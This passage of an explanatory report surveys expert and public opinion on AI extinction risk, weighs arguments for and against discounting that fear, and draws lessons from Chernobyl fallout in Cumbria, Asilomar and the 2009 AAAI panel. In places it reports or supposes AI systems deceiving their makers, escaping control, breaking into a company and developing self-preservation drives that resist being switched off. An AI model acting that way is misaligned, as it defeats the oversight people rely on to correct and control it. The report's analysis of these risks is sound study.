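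Other answers in the survey change with the wording. In 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The two descriptions are close in meaning, so the 56-year gap is a good reason to distrust precise numbers from this survey, including those for extinction.

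Critics also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and by describing the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. The most convincing evidence against this bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about machines smarter than humans. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of fear.

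In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones. In the 2024 results, 51 of every 100 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. If this group was three times as likely to reply, correcting for the bias would reduce the 51 to 17, alongside the 49 others. The true share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance would then still be 17 out of 66, or about 26%.

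AI Impacts does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, and says experts' predictions are inconsistent across different wordings. It defends the survey on the grounds that the answers disprove an earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The evidence is good enough to disprove that claim, but not for a government to work out whether the danger is 5%, 10% or far smaller.

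UCL asked respondents for their single greatest worry, which favours dangers that are familiar and already visible over those that are unlikely but severe. O'Donovan and colleagues also take a side, presenting the 3% as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to speculative risks. They offered no payment, and the questionnaire was available only in English. According to AI Impacts, they do not appear to report any effort to measure how non-respondents differed. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, and that respondents will have understood the terms differently.

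Both surveys probably include too few people from the companies that build frontier models. In UCL's survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and Portfolio notes that frontier companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find respondents. Both surveys are also old. UCL's answers date from mid-2024 and AI Impacts' latest from the end of that year, long before OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

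### Specialists, insiders and newer surveys

More recent studies have had to rely on smaller or more specialised groups. A team that included Peter Slattery of MIT consulted 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The team used the Delphi method, in which people rate each question anonymously, see how others reasoned, and then revise their answers. The experts thought that, if current trends continued, 18 of the 24 risks they rated each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030.

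That sounds more alarming than AI Impacts' result, but the team used a much lower threshold. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which need not involve any deaths. The experts also specialise in assessing risks from AI, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The categories overlap, so adding the 18 probabilities together would be wrong. The experts put the probability of five of the risks above 10% even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

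Even these specialists did not agree on a chief danger. When they chose their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. This is the self-improvement step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. If this difference holds more widely,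 surveys made up mostly of academics will understate how seriously people inside the companies take this scenario.

Some insiders give very high estimates of the risk of human extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of the same three companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found the speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

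In the newest survey, which is also one of the smallest, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's break-ins and the calls for a slowdown. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and that more than 40% gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. This single sample shows both patterns found in the larger surveys. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by about ten points even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random.

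### Researchers and the public compared

UCL borrowed several of its questions from a 2023 survey of UK adults by the Office for National Statistics, Britain's official statistics agency. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Nine percent of researchers thought the risks were greater, as did 28% of the public.

The two groups agreed much more about the harms. Both chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three from a list. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was a decline in social contact. The comparison with the UK public is loose because UCL surveyed researchers in 92 countries, although those in the UK answered much like the rest. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers and the public differ mainly over the benefits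 of AI. Less than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the UK public, thought that AI could do nothing to improve people's lives.

In the United States, a 2025 Pew Research Center comparison found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Both groups still wanted more regulation.

AI researchers are often both hopeful and fearful about AI. Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, compared them with a sample of the public, and grouped people statistically by their views of AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists (40.9%) was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. The public was more often sceptical (25.3%, compared with 9.5% of scientists) or had no clear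 pattern of views (45.9%, compared with 28.8%). In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, nearly half of the respondents who expected highly capable AI to do more good than harm still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The public worries more than experts do even though it generally expects AI to advance more slowly. Portfolio describes forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in which the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

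Researchers are also more divided than the public about the pace of AI. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them what speed of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. 34% chose slower, 34% chose faster, and 29% chose the current speed. By October 2026, nearly 40% of the Cybernews sample wanted the most powerful models to develop more slowly, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The difference may reflect a real change after the events of the summer, but the questions differ and the newer sample is small.

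Researchers agree more about safety research. In a 2016 survey, 47% of AI researchers wanted the field to give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a share of 68%, and in 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more of it. Many researchers evidently want more work on the dangers without wanting AI to slow down.

UCL also asked whether members of the public worry too much about the risks of AI, and researchers in companies were more likely to agree than those in universities. This does not seem to be because they have a lower opinion of the public's knowledge, since similar shares in companies, universities and the public sector thought that most people do not understand the potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Either commercial interest or inside knowledge could explain the gap, but the survey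 cannot distinguish between them. Company researchers were still slightly more likely to name job losses as their greatest worry in their written answers, at 9% compared with 7% of the other researchers.

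## Arguments for and against discounting the fear

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems follow human values, shared Coxon's concern. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

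Several scientists and writers replied that such warnings deserve much less weight. Their arguments rest on four premises, though few of these critics defend all four.

1. Extinction would take a long chain of unlikely steps. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point about engineered viruses in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.
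2. Forecasts of extinction rest on no special evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor hold this view, and have reposted their 2024 essay with a new introduction as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.
3. Talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.
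4. The story serves the companies that tell it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed it on everyone else.

Only the claims about chains and forecasts bear on how likely extinction is. If talk of extinction distracts people or helps a company, that may be a reason to talk about it less or to distrust the speaker, but it doesn't change how large the danger is.

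### The chain of steps

Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared making a deadly virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The parts have to come together in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right surroundings, and one piece out of place ruins the result. If this were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (Warrier, 2026) quotes an interviewee who makes the same point about AI in general, that "a long set of decisions" comes before any effect in the physical world.

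Suppose a disaster needs five steps, each with a 50% chance regardless of how the others turn out. Multiplying those chances gives about a 3% chance of disaster. If each step has an 80% chance instead, the result is about 33%. A moderately higher estimate for each step makes the overall estimate about ten times higher, so the number of steps alone is weak evidence that the disaster is unlikely.

Independence matters just as much. The general formula for five steps, A₁ to A₅, is

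P(all five) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₅ given A₁ to A₄)

Each factor is the chance of a step once the earlier ones have happened. When the steps share a cause, each one that happens makes the others more likely. Suppose future AI is equally likely to be very capable, giving each step a 90% chance, or much less capable, giving each a 10% chance. Each step taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is about 30% (half of 0.9⁵, plus a negligible amount), compared with 3% if the steps were independent.

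This is plausible for AI, since a system able to deceive its makers would probably also be good at hacking and biology. But the correlation can also be negative. If an early break-in frightened people into tightening security, the later steps would become harder and the overall probability could fall below 3%.

A chain also describes only one attempt by one route. Most candidate drugs fail, but companies still produce drugs because they keep trying. Twenty independent attempts with a 3% chance each would succeed at least once a little under half the time. Two people on the other side of the argument told Scripps News how an AI system might get around Xing's obstacles. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, said a system might trick a person into making and releasing the virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said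 it might use an automated laboratory. Both suggestions assume a system far more capable than today's.

Sceptics can point to real safeguards that have held. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, write that a gallon of anthrax could end human life if suitably distributed, yet none of the hostile states suspected of holding anthrax has used it this way. They credit deterrence, which might not work on a machine. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if armed forces brought AI into the decision to launch, or if AI gained unauthorised access. The chance of a given step towards catastrophe can therefore change, and people partly control it.

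Narayanan also told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks separate a rise in AI's abilities from its effects on the world, good or bad, and that those effects will take decades. He and Kapoor set out this wider view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. If Narayanan is right, people will have time to notice failures and fix them. But he said the bottlenecks apply especially to getting something useful out of AI across an economy. A criminal, or a system that had escaped control, might not face bottlenecks such as a hospital's purchasing process.

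The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that machines will surpass people in general intelligence. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom. In an earlier exchange he had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others and has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later versions will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. This is a good answer to the claim that we can't rank intelligence, but a weaker one to the point about experiments, since even a brilliant system making a virus would have to wait for it to grow.

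*AI Survival Stories* (2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive and uses them to make rough estimates of the probability of destruction. Starting from survival rather than extinction matters because anyone can make either outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If survival needed five independent safeguards to hold, each with an 80% chance, humanity's chance of surviving would be only 33%. Nobody has shown that survival needs five safeguards or that extinction needs five independent steps.

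### Forecasts without a tested method

Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of extinction risk, unlike almost every other forecast a policymaker sees, do not come from a validated method. They say forecasters present speculation as measurement, but do not accuse them of intending to mislead. They think numbers are useful in most forecasting, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

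Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government must explain itself when it restricts its citizens, unlike a horse-racing tipster, whose advice people can ignore. They think the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that more burdensome policies need better explanations.

Heidy Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could prove them wrong. Nobody can usefully test a forecast of extinction, but researchers can test parts of the argument behind it, such as whether systems resist being switched off or how much a system helps a novice work with a pathogen.

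*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new attempt to use smaller disasters in this way. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Over time, people can compare the forecasts of smaller losses with what happens. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction would kill far more people, so it must be even less likely. These figures contradict Hubinger's 10% within a decade, though neither Hubinger nor the AI forecasters have any experience of human extinction to draw on.

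If no method can support an estimate of 10%, none can support one in a million either, so Narayanan and Kapoor's critique gives governments a reason to ignore such estimates, but not to treat the danger as zero. They concede in their essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. Narayanan also told Mounk that such threats are "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were researching them.

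### Attention to present harms

Critics who call fear of AI a distraction differ on what it distracts from. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI used in war. Harford worries that discussion of AI draws attention away from other dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse.

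Swoboda and colleagues interpret the argument as a claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy, letting companies steer the debate towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems. One of the team works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, so the team has a side in this dispute, but evidence for the causal claim is still missing.

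Fear of extinction doesn't seem to crowd out other fears about AI. September 2026 was full of headlines about the end of humanity, yet in the October poll by ABC News and its partners, far more Americans saw a high risk of hacking or job losses from AI than of extinction. AI Impacts' respondents were also more concerned about false information than about loss of control. Both surveys are snapshots, so they can't show what people would have said if nobody had mentioned extinction.

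Attention to extinction could still displace attention to present harm among legislators and editors, because a committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has only so many front pages. Opinion polls don't measure how they divide their time, so Lennard and Marcus could be right that officials neglect present harm even if the public does not. To show it, they would need to compare what legislatures and newsrooms did before and after extinction became a prominent subject. Even then, some measures would address both concerns. Better computer security, for example, protects people from criminals using AI as well as from an AI system that has escaped control.

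### Who gains from the story

Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. According to the myth, AI must be especially dangerous because it is the product of special genius, and only the geniuses can be trusted to explain it. He thinks the companies have promoted this myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that doomsday stories also help the leading companies recruit certain kinds of people.

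Warnings of catastrophe would be an odd way to advertise AI. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman whose microwave oven will leave your family unable to work and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Those percentages echo figures that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have given for AI. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, drawing on an analysis by MIT Technology Review, also doubts that such warnings are good marketing, though it accepts that companies gain from making AI look transformative. Both sides could be right about different audiences, since a world-changing danger may attract investors or young engineers but will not attract customers or regulators.

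AI companies may have spread the story, but Ball's own history suggests they took it from people outside the industry rather than inventing it. He notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that Stephen Hawking regularly warned about it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers.

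A speaker's stake in a claim is a good reason to look for other sources. There are many, including the worried researchers in AI Impacts' survey, most of whom do not work for the leading companies. Ignoring every company statement would remove some of the highest estimates and most of the inside knowledge, but a good deal of concern would remain.

### The argument for serious effort

People who want governments to act on the danger have a shorter argument.

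1. Many informed people give extinction a probability too large to ignore. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, offers a version of this, pointing out that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take seriously the idea that AI will soon far surpass humans.
2. The loss would be irreversible. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, record Roman Yampolskiy's argument that people can recover from a failure of computer security but get no second chance after an existential disaster.
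3. The danger therefore warrants serious effort. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI experts and public figures signed, says that reducing it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The estimates are large. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Elon Musk puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, Hinton at 10% to 20%, and Amodei at 10% to 25%. A change of mind can be more informative than a fixed opinion. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

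But the experts themselves give reasons not to rely on their estimates. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, says much the same and guesses that AI doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that, given the choice, he would worry about an escaped virus rather than an escaped AI.

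Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* credits Marcus with the observation that most AI insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields the disaster would come from. This is a serious objection to an AI researcher's opinion about pathogens, and Xing's doubts strengthen it because Xing knows both fields. It is a weaker objection to an opinion about whether people can control an advanced AI system, because that is a question about AI.

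Many worried researchers have read the same books and talked to the same colleagues, so if one of them is wrong, others are probably wrong for the same reason. A thousand of them therefore provide less evidence than a thousand people who had reached the same view independently. The same is true of researchers who dismiss the danger.

Expert opinion can still support the claim that the probability of extinction from AI is not negligible. Anyone who puts it below one in a million would have to be almost certain that Hinton, Christiano and about half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed are badly mistaken, and nobody has the evidence for that much confidence. But expert opinion is not precise enough to establish whether the probability is 1% or 20%, a difference that matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend.

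Some advocates argue that even a very small risk justifies action. The forum post *the basic argument for ai safety* says that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology we can't be confident of surviving is enough to call for urgent investigation and precautions. That 1% is the chance of building the technology, so the chance of extinction could be far smaller.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that weighing other harms against extinction can make almost any sacrifice look tolerable, however improbable the extinction. It offers the Manhattan Project as a better model. In 1942 scientists on what became that project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it,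 and found that it could not. The first test went ahead in 1945.

The example supports both sides. The scientists investigated the fear until they had an answer, even though it sounded absurd, and they kept working on the bomb even though the stakes were infinite. AI researchers have no equation that could settle their question, so their investigation could go on for years without an answer. The evidence above easily justifies "serious effort" in the sense of investigating the risk. Stopping or slowing AI needs a further argument about the downsides of doing so and about what rule to follow when nobody can supply the probability.

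### What divides the camps

Field found that experts' beliefs tend to cluster around two views of AI, as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. People who think future AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that we can simply switch it off and that others overstate the risk. The table gives average agreement with six of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

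| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
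| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hold surprisingly similar views on whether an advanced system would try to preserve itself. They differ much more over whether AGI is near and whether people could turn off a system that misbehaved. An academic may therefore accept that an advanced system would try to stay on, but not worry because people could turn it off. Views on this also correlate with views on whether to build AGI. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning a system off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it.

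The beliefs within each outlook are more loosely linked than the word "camps" suggests. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match, so many respondents could hold a mixture of beliefs from both. The figures in the left-hand column are also rough because the sample included so few safety researchers. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought that people overstate those risks.

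Koçak and colleagues studied arguments instead of ratings. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasons behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many well-known AI researchers and executives. They sorted the reasons into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. On extinction, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts.

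LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of AI, but they differ over how fast its abilities will grow and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and expects people's own AI assistants to block hostile ones, much as a filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without an error.

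This is partly encouraging, because evidence can change a forecast more easily than a value. But Koçak and colleagues also mention an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement. Their own method is limited because podcast guests are not a random sample, people may not say what they privately think, and the models had to fill in at least one unstated reason for 76% of the conclusions. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

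### Jobs, deception and misuse

The arguments Xing, Narayanan, Kapoor and Ball make for discounting extinction are not reasons to worry less about other harms from AI, such as losing a job or being deceived. Voice-cloning fraud takes only a few steps, and criminals already commit it. Banks and police can count the victims, so nobody has to guess its probability from theory alone. Marcus and Lennard complain that the fear of extinction distracts from these harms, which they want to get more attention.

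Disputes over these nearer dangers also involve less outright contradiction than disputes over extinction. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and asked whether one speaker could hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about extinction, 37% of those about jobs, and 26% of those about human relationships. Two people who seem to disagree about jobs or relationships could therefore often both be right.

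Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will recover without government help. Economists can study both questions. They also disagree about whether the change is worth the instability, which is a matter of values. The dispute over companion chatbots is almost entirely about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes one, cites measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not contest her figures, but he questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good anyone should be measuring.

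## What it means for scientists to take a public fear seriously

Scientists can take a fear seriously without sharing it. The physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere took the idea seriously, then rejected it. A researcher may also share a fear but not take it seriously, for example by putting the chance of extinction from AI at 10% in a survey and then doing nothing about it.

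Feelings are hard to check, so looking at what scientists do is more useful. Five tests cover most of what people seem to want when they ask scientists to take a fear seriously.

1. Scientists acknowledge the fear as a claim that could be true.
2. They investigate whether it is well founded.
3. They tell the public what they find, including what they do not know and what they got wrong.
4. They change their own conduct if the findings call for it.
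5. They give the public a part in deciding what to do.

The bomb physicists acknowledged the fear, investigated it, and found no reason to change course. But they worked in wartime secrecy, so the public neither heard about the danger nor had any say in whether the test went ahead. Scientists can do everything on this list by themselves except share the decision, which may be why they so often leave that out. Sharing it is still necessary when the calculations are good, because a physicist can work out how likely an accident is but can't use physics to decide how much risk is worth bearing, or for what.

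### The deficit model and the sheep farmers of Cumbria

Scientists who leave the public out often assume that people fear a technology because they do not understand it, an assumption known as the deficit model. O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists and policymakers have commonly explained public mistrust this way, and that social research has found the explanation flawed. Under this model, the remedy is to explain the science better, and there is little point in consulting people who lack the relevant knowledge.

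Much of the case against it goes back to Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which draws on long interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the air and onto British hills. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government banned farmers in the worst-affected areas from moving or slaughtering their sheep. It said the ban would last three weeks, but in July extended it indefinitely. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), the restrictions at first affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, and the government did not lift the last of them until 2012.

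The three-week forecast had a reasonable basis but relied on a wrong assumption about the soil. Lambs excrete about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. Early samples of Cumbrian lamb measured 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, and the official limit was 1,000. A lamb that took in no more caesium would therefore have been under the limit in about a week. The scientists assumed that the soil would lock the caesium away, as lowland clay does. But upland soil is acid and peaty, and caesium stays free in it for plants to absorb, so the lambs kept eating it.

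Scientists, not the farmers, found this error over the next two years, while investigating why contamination stayed so high. The farmers' expertise was in sheep. In one trial, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on hillside plots and fenced sheep in to graze there. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition inside a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but there is so little of it that, as one farmer said, it would have become "a desert in days".

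Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex that had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the ratio of two forms of caesium identified the source. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old material from Sellafield would contain about ten times as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while fresh fallout from Chernobyl would contain only about twice as much. It later emerged that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire, so the experts had been wrong to rule out Sellafield completely, although some farmers had also been wrong to blame it for all the caesium.

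Wynne argues that the farmers' distrust came from experience rather than a lack of information. They remembered the secrecy about the fire, had watched two confident predictions fail, and had never heard anyone admit a mistake. They also saw how rough the measurements were. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, then the official retested them and got the number down to three. A representative of the farmers' union said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

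The study doesn't show that the public is usually right, since its evidence comes from one district and some farmers' theories contradicted each other. A cover-up would mean the scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last, while arrogance would mean they hadn't known and wouldn't say so. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book modeled on Wynne's study, called it "hardly surprising" that local people had difficulty with science and distrusted experts. But people who misunderstand isotopes can still know more about sheep than a government scientist does.

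Relations improved when farmers began helping the monitoring teams and discussing the results with them. Scientists from a local research institute, who were open about what they did not know, earned far more trust than the ministry in London. In 2010 farmers attended a workshop on a new estimate of the risk to people who ate the lamb. Even the more highly exposed consumers would receive less than 0.09 millisieverts of radiation a year on average, well below the usual reference level of 1. After a public consultation, the government ended the precautionary restrictions.

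The parallel with AI is closer for some fears than for others. A teacher knows what chatbots have done to homework, and a truck driver knows which parts of the job would be hard to automate, much as the farmers knew their sheep. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI that surpasses human intelligence, so the public's claim to a say in decisions about extinction risk has to rest on the fact that everyone would bear the loss.

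### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists in the 1970s changed their conduct before any disaster forced them to. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group of them published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced this moratorium with containment rules. Laboratories needed stronger barriers for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and some experiments remained off limits.

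Few scientists have done better at acknowledging a danger, examining it openly and changing their own work because of it. But this fear began among the scientists, so they didn't have to overcome the suspicion that the people raising it were ignorant.

The DNA researchers also had some advantages that AI researchers lack. Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the DNA experiments put the researchers themselves at immediate risk, and that physical containment dealt with much of the danger. AI researchers might agree to ban a particular product, such as autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the techniques behind it would be much harder because self-driving cars and automated trading need them too.

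Critics complained that the biologists had kept the decision to themselves. The biologists had treated the problem mainly as one of laboratory safety, which they were competent to judge. People living near a laboratory, who would have shared the consequences of an escape, might have asked other questions, such as whether the research was worth any risk at all. The rules may have been sensible anyway, but that doesn't settle who should have decided which questions to ask.

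### The AAAI panel

AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in February 2009. The year before, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. AAAI asked the panel to report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panellists noted a tendency among the public, science-fiction writers and futurists to dwell on utopia or catastrophe and overlook everything in between. The panellists were sceptical of an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by computers) and of a large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining "the overall comfort of scientists",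 and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

The panel offered more than reassurance. Some panellists wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better and work out how likely it was, and the panel broadly supported work on checking how complex systems behave. A separate group considered how criminals and hostile governments might use AI, for example in computer viruses that learn about their victims. The panel's chairs knew of no such case, but members thought researchers should work on defences before one appeared, which looks like good advice seventeen years later.

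The panel therefore acknowledged the public's anxiety and published a view of it, but its investigation consisted only of several months of discussion by email and phone, followed by one meeting. The public's only role was to be told that the probabilities were low, which is a mild form of the deficit model. Like the reassurance given to the Cumbrian farmers, the panel's reassurance depended heavily on the experts' confidence. The panellists had better grounds for confidence in one respect, because progress in AI had been slow enough that researchers openly called it disappointing.

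The panel had one lasting effect on the field's conduct, a long-running project on AI's effects on society that Horvitz (2014) traces back to it in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. In slides written some five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members saw no great urgency and felt that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. By then a good fraction of AI researchers had become more concerned, mainly because of progress in their own field rather than public anxiety, as machines were at last learning to see and hear.

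Opinion has since moved further from the comfort of 2009. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives more results from the Cybernews survey of October 2026, which had a small sample. About 64% of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8% found it not at all plausible.

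### Open letters on AI

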